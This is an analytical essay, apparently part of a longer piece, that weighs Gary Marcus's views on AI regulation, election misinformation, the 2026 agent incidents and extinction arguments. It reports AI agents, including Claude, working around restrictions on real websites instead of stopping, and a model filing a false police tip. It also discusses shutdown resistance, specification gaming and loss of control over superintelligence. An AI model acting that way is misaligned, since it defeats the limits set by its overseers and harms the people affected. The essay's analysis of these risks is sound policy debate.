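But Marcus and Altman wanted the agency to regulate different AI systems. Altman told Senator Mazie Hirono that licensing was for models approaching AGI, not for what models could do at the time. He suggested a threshold based on computing power or, preferably, on capabilities such as manipulating people's beliefs. Marcus based his threshold on the number of users. His scheme would require approval for a weak chatbot with 100 million users, which Altman's might exempt. It would not require a review of a powerful model that a company kept in its laboratory, though Altman's could require a licence for it.

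The comparison with medicines is limited because a clinical trial tests a drug for a particular condition, whereas people use a chatbot for almost anything. No review before release could cover every use, so the power to recall a product matters more than the initial approval. Large companies could also come to control the agency meant to restrain them, a danger Marcus raised himself when he warned of rules so burdensome that only big companies could comply. Senator Josh Hawley thought such capture likely and suggested letting injured people sue instead. Marcus wanted to keep lawsuits as one tool, but objected that they can take a decade or more and that existing law has gaps. For example, wholesale misinformation may harm the public without giving any one person a clear case.

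Marcus pressed Altman, the head of OpenAI, to discuss the dangers of AGI even though he himself thought it was decades away. The subcommittee's chair, Richard Blumenthal, had just quoted Altman's earlier statement that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence, and had suggested that Altman might have been thinking of jobs. Marcus said that AGI would eventually replace a large share of human work, but that it was not close, and "maybe let's say it's 50 years". This was plainly a round number rather than a careful forecast, though it is far later than the dates he has given since. He then pointed out that Altman had not named his worst fear, and said he doubted that it was unemployment. Altman answered that he feared his industry would cause "significant harm to the world" and that things could go "quite wrong", but he did not mention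 extinction.

### Misinformation and the 2024 elections

Marcus's most testable warning about misinformation was about the 2024 US election. He told Marketplace in April 2023 that it was going to be a "train wreck". He predicted that people would flood the public with illustrated fake news stories, in many variations, until nobody could tell what was real.

The evidence does not support this. In *We Looked at 78 Election Deepfakes* (2024), the computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan examined 78 known uses of AI in that year's elections around the world. Half involved no intent to deceive. In the rest, people could have made similar fakes cheaply without AI. Meta, the owner of Facebook, reported that AI content made up less than 1% of the misinformation its fact-checkers identified around major elections that year.

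These findings do not rule out subtler effects, such as a general loss of trust, which Marcus also feared. But they reveal a gap in his reasoning. LLMs made false stories easier to produce, as he expected, though producing them had never been very hard. A liar also needs an audience that will see the story and wants to believe it, which a language model does not provide.

### The agent incidents of 2026

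Marcus has a much better record on AI agents. At the 2023 hearing he said he was frightened by Auto-GPT, an early open-source program that let a language model use the internet and write code. He thought it was probably fine for such systems to run searches, but worried about more intrusive actions, such as ordering equipment or chemicals.

In 2026 agents began to cause many incidents of this kind. Marcus (2026), in *AI agent incident toll has risen to tens of thousands*, relayed an Axios report of at least tens of thousands of incidents at OpenAI and other companies. One involved Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. In October Anthropic reported, in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*, that Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites, some of which belonged to US government agencies. In most cases Claude had worked around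 a restriction instead of stopping. Anthropic suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations.

The harm so far falls well short of what Marcus fears. Most of the incidents in the Axios report had no known effect on the real world, and Anthropic called the impact of its own cases minimal. It is also hard to judge the danger from the number of incidents without knowing how many tasks agents carried out in the same period. Still, giving these systems internet access did create security problems, as Marcus had told the Senate three years earlier that it would.

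The incidents only partly support the claim that *mediocre* AI is the danger. One that fits the label well involved Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller and older model, which submitted a false tip to a Philadelphia police site about unsolved murders, as Fortune reported in October 2026. But many of the agents were skilled as well as unreliable. To work around a restriction, an agent has to find another route and follow it successfully, where a weaker model might get stuck.

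This is a problem for the first step of the 2023 argument. Marcus treated access as something people hand over, like the nuclear codes, which is why intelligence seemed to matter so little. But an agent that can enter a system nobody meant it to use has gained access through skill. Intelligence is then a source of power, and more capable agents will be able to enter more systems. Marcus himself has cited evidence that supports this. *We must recall open-ended AI agents with internet access from the market* (2026) quotes David Robinson, who had recently left OpenAI, as saying that the industry's technology was more capable and posed more risk than six months earlier.

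The word "unreliable" also covers two faults. In 2023 Marcus mostly used it for mistakes, such as invented articles and bad medical advice, and better models may make fewer of those. Many of the 2026 agents instead succeeded at something nobody had authorised, and greater competence alone will not fix that. Marcus wrote in 2023 that "the real issue is control", which has held up better than his emphasis on mediocrity. It also brings him closer to people who worry about superintelligence, although his reasoning differs from theirs.

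### A recall, but not a ban

In September 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar proposed the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act. According to a summary that Marcus reproduced in *The new Sanders-Casar Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* (2026), the bill would pause all AI development in the United States and ban systems that match or exceed human cognitive performance. Violators would face 20 years in prison.

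Marcus opposed the bill. He argued that a permanent ban by one country on all research into superhuman AI was too broad and would guarantee that the United States fell behind. He thought the bill's sponsors were naive about how hard it is to measure AI against human performance, and that they focused on hypothetical future risks and neglected current ones. But he accepted that a temporary pause might be necessary, perhaps even for several years, until regulators and researchers had better ideas. He also repeated his call for an AI agency.

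He recommended replacing the ban with wording by Aguirre, the organiser of the 2023 letter. Developers could continue to build narrow tools and systems well below the frontier. Before building anything with a greater combination of intelligence, generality and autonomy, they would have to show an independent authority, "with high assurance", that they could control it. For the most advanced systems this might work much like a ban for years, since methods of controlling them are still imperfect. But a company could end it by producing evidence, without waiting for Congress to change the law. Marcus liked the incentive this would give companies to do the necessary research.

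This position is also stricter than the one he took in 2023, when he told the Senate that research had to continue and that limits should apply to release to very large numbers of people. Aguirre's wording would restrict development itself.

Later that month Marcus called for a temporary recall of general-purpose agents, and he repeated the demand in October after Anthropic's disclosures. He compared the agents to a car with defective brakes, which the maker should take off the market until it fixes the brakes. The Trump administration had asked companies only for more disclosure, which Marcus likened to asking criminals to file monthly reports on their crimes. He also argued on television, in PBS News' *Self-regulation 'not enough' for AI safety, Gary Marcus says* (2026), that the companies could not be left to police themselves. President Trump responded to calls for stronger safeguards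 by saying that the country must not lose its lead over China.

A recall follows from the powers Marcus wanted for an agency in 2023, and it would protect customers and the people their agents deal with. But it would not have covered some of the incidents that prompted the proposal, because Anthropic's cases arose in its own evaluations and internal use. A recall does not stop a developer from testing the product or building the next one. Aguirre's wording comes closer to addressing this, because a company would have to satisfy the authority before developing a more powerful system, even if it did not plan to sell it.

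## Where does he disagree with people who fear extinction, and does a later AGI answer them?

Marcus wants AI companies to show that they can control an advanced system before they build it. Many people who think AI could kill everyone want the same thing. But Marcus is not one of them, and in September 2026 he attacked their reasoning and their influence.

The best-known statement of their case is *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), a book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit. Together with the forecast that many of them add about timing, the argument goes roughly like this:

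1. Someone will build superintelligence.
2. This may happen soon.
3. Nobody will know how to control it.
4. It will have a motive to get rid of people, or to do something that kills them as a side effect.
5. It will have the means to kill all of them.

### Which premises he accepts

Marcus accepts the first premise: in *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans* (Marcus, 2026), he wrote that machines are not superintelligent yet but presumably will be eventually. He rejects the second premise, as he did in 2023, when he wrote that nobody was close to building super-smart machines.

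On control, he largely agrees with the people he criticises. His 2023 essay *p(doom)* disputed the argument of Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, that AI would be like a brilliant but undomineering member of staff and that humans would always set the agenda. Marcus replied that LeCun had assumed his conclusion, since everyone wants to design AI that way and the question is whether they can. In July 2025 he called it "a mess" to rely on training data alone for alignment (getting an AI's goals to match what people want), but he still hoped that researchers would find better methods.

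His view on whether AI would want to take over has shifted a little. In 2023 he wrote that nobody had any idea whether a superintelligence would try to dominate people, and he called Yudkowsky's belief that it would do so by default a large, unproven assumption. In September 2026 he said he did not believe that machines were trying to take over, "at least not at present nor anytime soon". He has also called AI malice unlikely. The philosopher Nick Bostrom tells a story of a superintelligence that is told to make paper clips and turns everything into them, including people, which Marcus has dismissed as contrived.

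But the paper-clip story involves no malice. A machine can't make paper clips once someone has switched it off, so a system that pursues almost any goal hard enough has a reason to resist being switched off. Developers also struggle to specify the right goal. Brookings' *Are AI existential risks real—and what should we do about them?* (2025) gives the example of an AI that researchers trained to collect points in a racing game. It learned to drive in circles picking up points and never finished the race. This toy example can't establish that a superintelligence would turn on humanity, but it shows why the absence of malice is not much comfort. Marcus's answer from 2023, that nobody knows, seems safer to me.

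Marcus disagrees most strongly with the fifth premise. Humans are resourceful, genetically diverse and live all over the planet. Covid killed about one person in a thousand, and he doubts that even a nuclear war would kill everybody. *Extinction of the human species* (2025) similarly argues that, to cause extinction, a catastrophe would have to eliminate virtually everyone, in every environment people inhabit, and leave any survivors unable to sustain themselves. Marcus adds that people who predict extinction are in effect predicting a war between humans and machines, yet seem to know nothing about how wars work.

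### Extinction, catastrophe and a figure of 3%

In June 2023 Marcus told AFP, in an interview carried by the Taipei Times, that he was "not personally that concerned about extinction risk", at least for now, because the scenarios were not concrete. He found it easier to imagine someone using AI to manipulate markets, the United States wrongly blaming Russia, and the dispute escalating into nuclear war. In *p(doom)*, named after the slang for the probability that AI kills everyone, he put the chance of extinction at neither 0% nor 100%. He thought a catastrophe, which he defined as an event that kills at least 1% of people (about 80 million today), was much more likely.

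In a May 2025 debate with the podcaster Liron Shapira, Marcus argued that catastrophe was likely but that the chance of extinction was low. In July, in *Why my p(doom) has risen, dramatically*, he raised his estimate to "maybe 3%". He raised it because of Elon Musk, not because of any leap in AI's abilities. Musk's company xAI could not stop its model Grok from praising Hitler, and Musk had said that even if AI turned out badly, he would like to be alive to see it. Marcus imagined a reckless and very powerful person filling the world with robots whose software nobody could control.

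Marcus's estimate of 3% is high for an outcome this bad, and not far from the estimates of people he considers alarmist. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's Alignment Science team, puts the chance of extinction within a decade at more than 10%. Marcus set no deadline, so the figures are not strictly comparable. It is also unclear how seriously to take his, since the essay never explains how the robots would reach everyone and ends by warning of "significant harm to the world", a much weaker claim. Geoffrey Hinton, whose own estimate is 10% to 20%, has said that anyone who gives such a number is reporting a gut feeling, according to Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026).

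Marcus did not sign the one-sentence statement of May 2023 that called for the risk of extinction from AI to be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Sam Altman did, and Marcus thought it fair to ask why people who believed in the risk were working on AI at all. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute released a statement calling for a prohibition on developing superintelligence, to be lifted only with strong public support and broad scientific consensus that development will be safe and controllable (full text in Hardin (2026), *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition*). The institute does not name Marcus among the prominent signatories, but he may be among the almost 65,000 people who signed. In September 2026 he endorsed a similar demand worded by Anthony Aguirre, the institute's director.

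### The book and Coxon's warning

Marcus reviewed Yudkowsky and Soares's book for the Times Literary Supplement in 2025. Max Tegmark, the president of the Future of Life Institute, had called it the most important book of the decade, while the New York Times had likened it to Scientology. Marcus thought the truth lay between these views. In *If Anyone Builds It, Does Everybody Die?*, he advised readers, "Don't panic. Don't dismiss." A year later he still praised the book as a call to take AI risk seriously, but he found its account of how AI would wipe out humanity unconvincing. In *More Was Possible*, Clara Collier made the related complaint that the book does not fully explain some of its premises.

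The argument reached a much larger audience on 8 September 2026, when Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic. Coxon had spent about three years at OpenAI and Anthropic, and accused both of "gambling with our lives" in a race to build self-improving superintelligence. Fortune's *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026) reports that more than 100 million people saw the posts overnight. Hubinger publicly backed Coxon and added that Anthropic did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence.

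Marcus's first response, in *Two dire warnings*, was fairly sympathetic. He thought Coxon was wrong about timing and exaggerated what AI would soon do, but found the description of how people in the two companies think plausible and disturbing. He was much harsher on 10 September, after Coxon told Anderson Cooper that humanity might not be here in five years. He defended Coxon against personal attacks but wrote that he had never seen anyone from that movement explain, with any sophistication, how a motive and superintelligence would lead to every human's death.

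People who fear extinction reply that nobody can foresee the plans of something much cleverer than themselves. An amateur football team can be sure of losing to professionals without knowing how they will score. Marcus made a similar point in 2023, when he wrote that "poverty-of-the-imagination arguments" have a poor record, since some people could not imagine aircraft or nuclear weapons. He added that his own failure to think of a compelling scenario did not mean there wasn't one. By that standard, Coxon's failure to describe one is only weak evidence against extinction.

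The football argument is limited because it only addresses who would win. The winners of a war rarely kill everyone on the losing side, and a machine that had got what it wanted might have no reason to hunt down people on remote islands. Paul Christiano, a former head of alignment at OpenAI who joined its board that week, expects people to lose control of superintelligence permanently unless alignment becomes more robust. According to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026), he wrote that "most people could die" in that case, but he did not say everyone could.

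This helps Marcus less than it might seem. Existential risk normally includes a permanent collapse of humanity's prospects as well as extinction, so a permanent machine takeover could qualify even if millions of people survived. Marcus may well be right that killing the last survivors would be very hard, but someone who fears losing control of the future could agree and be just as worried.

### Has talk of doom made AI companies richer?

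Marcus thinks many people in the companies sincerely believe that AI could kill everyone, and he does not accuse Coxon or Hubinger of lying. But he argues that a decade of such warnings has made those companies wealthier and more powerful, because every warning brings in billions more from investors. He also says that the movement has raised perhaps a billion dollars without producing a working solution to the control problem. He lists the pause letter among the movement's publicity successes, and he signed that letter, so if he is right about the effect of such publicity, he contributed to it.

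The charge has some support, because fear of what AI might do seems to have helped create two of the companies now racing to build it. Transformer's *Book Review* describes Yudkowsky's early warnings about the power of AI as "intoxicating" as well as alarming, and mentions the young Greg Brockman, who later co-founded OpenAI. The Spectator's *The end is nigh* credits Yudkowsky with a part in the decision to start OpenAI. In 2021 a group left OpenAI to found Anthropic, which has long presented itself as the more safety-minded company.

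The claim about investors is harder to support. Marcus offers no evidence that money follows the warnings, and investors already have a reason to back companies whose products sell. Hubinger's post appeared weeks before Anthropic was due to sell shares to the public at a valuation of up to $2 trillion, and many people took it for either a blunder or marketing. But a company does not obviously gain from a senior employee announcing that it has no plan for controlling its future product. Coxon denied that the warning was a "marketing stunt". Bernie Sanders cited the builders' own fears when he announced a bill to ban superintelligence, a ban that would destroy much of what investors are paying for.

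A narrower version of the charge holds up better, which is that company leaders seem willing to warn of extinction as long as the warning doesn't require them to stop. Altman, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind all signed the 2023 statement on extinction, which committed them to nothing specific. Tegmark writes in *Which side of the AI safety community are you in?* that he offered the 2025 statement to the chief executives of all the leading US companies, and none signed.

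The science writer Philip Ball, in *We're all going to die, but not from AI*, goes further than Marcus and says the AI industry itself imposed the extinction story. But Bostrom published his book on superintelligence in 2014, and Stephen Hawking, Tegmark and the computer scientist Stuart Russell warned about losing control of AI the same year, before OpenAI existed. Some worried people also have no stake in the industry. The mathematician Ben Green (2026), in *Open letter from Fellows of the Royal Society on AI existential risk*, announced that 42 mathematicians had written to the society's president about the speed of AI development. The organisers excluded anyone who had collaborated with the industry, including Terence Tao, who supported the letter. Mathematicians have seen first-hand how fast AI is improving, but this gives them no special knowledge of whether it would kill anyone.

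In Talking Points Memo's *More Questions About AI Dangers, With Questions From Gary Marcus*, Josh Marshall doubts that anyone has a basis for putting a probability on extinction. He agrees with Marcus that most people who predict it know little about the fields their scenarios depend on. But he thinks it is too easy to dismiss the warnings as hype, since developers are rapidly advancing a technology that often does things they did not intend.

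### Could AI soon be improving AI?

The proof of the Riemann hypothesis in November 2026 gave people who fear extinction a new reason to expect superintelligence soon. Yudkowsky, whom Mowshowitz quotes, argued that the same methods should make AI very good at anything with a definite test, including making better AI. He compared the proof to a private company announcing that it had produced a million tons of uranium enriched to 15%, which is below weapons grade, though the production line might eventually reach it.

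Some people suggested that the problem had been easier than mathematicians thought. Soares replied that finding radically more efficient AI algorithms might also be easier than people think. Häggström, himself a mathematician, expects that within months AI could be good enough at research to start a cycle in which each system builds a better one. He notes that the mathematician Andrew Sutherland had already treated such a proof as a warning sign in 2024, when he said he would not want to meet an AI that could prove the hypothesis.

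Marcus had played down the proof, arguing that computers can check answers in mathematics but rarely in other fields. That is less reassuring about AI research, where a good deal can be checked, for example by trying a new training method and measuring whether the model improves. Each check is much slower and more expensive than running Lean, because it requires training a model, and an idea that works on small models may fail on large ones. So it seems reasonable to expect AI to speed up AI research, but the proof alone is weak evidence for a runaway cycle within months. The proof is also much more relevant to how soon superintelligence might arrive than to whether it would kill everyone.

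### What a later AGI would change

Suppose Marcus is right about timing and Coxon is wrong. The effect on the risk depends on the period in question, as a simple formula shows:

risk of extinction by a given year = P(superintelligence by then) × P(nobody can control it) × P(everyone dies as a result)

If, for illustration, the second probability is 50% and the third is 20%, a 60% chance of superintelligence by 2036 means a 6% risk of extinction by then, while a 10% chance means a 1% risk. A later arrival therefore greatly reduces the risk over the next decade, the period Coxon and Hubinger were talking about.

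But Marcus expects superintelligence eventually. If its arrival is almost certain in the long run, the total risk is about 10% in both cases. A delay postpones that risk, but lowers it only if people use the time to improve the other two numbers. For example, if twenty more years of research halved the chance of losing control, the total would fall to 5%.

Brookings argued in July 2025 that there was plenty of time. It accepted that developers must solve alignment before building general intelligence, but wanted most of the effort to go to more urgent harms. It cited a remark attributed to the AI researcher Andrew Ng, that worrying about existential risk is like worrying about overpopulation on Mars. Its main evidence was that AI agents were nowhere near doing AI research as well as an ordinary human technician. METR found that by November 2026, agents could often finish software tasks that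 take a skilled person more than a day.

Stuart Russell had already answered Ng's kind of argument in his book *Human Compatible* (2019). If astronomers found a large asteroid on course to hit the Earth in 2069, he wrote, nobody would wait until 2068 to start work, because nobody could say how long a solution would take. AI is a harder case because nobody knows when AGI will arrive either, so people cannot work out how late they could safely start preparing.

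Waiting until AGI feels close is risky for the same reason. It is even riskier if Marcus is right that AGI needs new ideas. A new approach could remain in obscure papers for years and then produce striking results shortly before it produces AGI. Anyone who had waited for those results would have very little time left.

Sceptics reply, with good reason, that safety work may be wasted if nobody knows what kind of machine it is for. A researcher in 1990 who set out to make AGI safe would probably have prepared for something unlike an LLM. The objection is stronger if Marcus is right about architecture, since methods for controlling an LLM might not work on a system that reasons with symbols and an explicit model of the world.

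Some preparation, however, does not depend on the design. Brookings suggests that work on the misbehaviour of today's models may provide clues for later ones, and the hybrids Marcus admires still contain an LLM. Audits, liability and an agency that can recall products would be useful whatever AGI turns out to be. In the Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release*, Dan Hendrycks, who later wrote the definition of AGI with Marcus, argued for setting up institutions early, pointing out that the public had paid no attention to pandemics before Covid. Marcus did not sign that statement, but in *p(doom)* he drew much the same lesson from climate change, arguing that the world had waited too long to act on it and should not repeat the mistake with AI.
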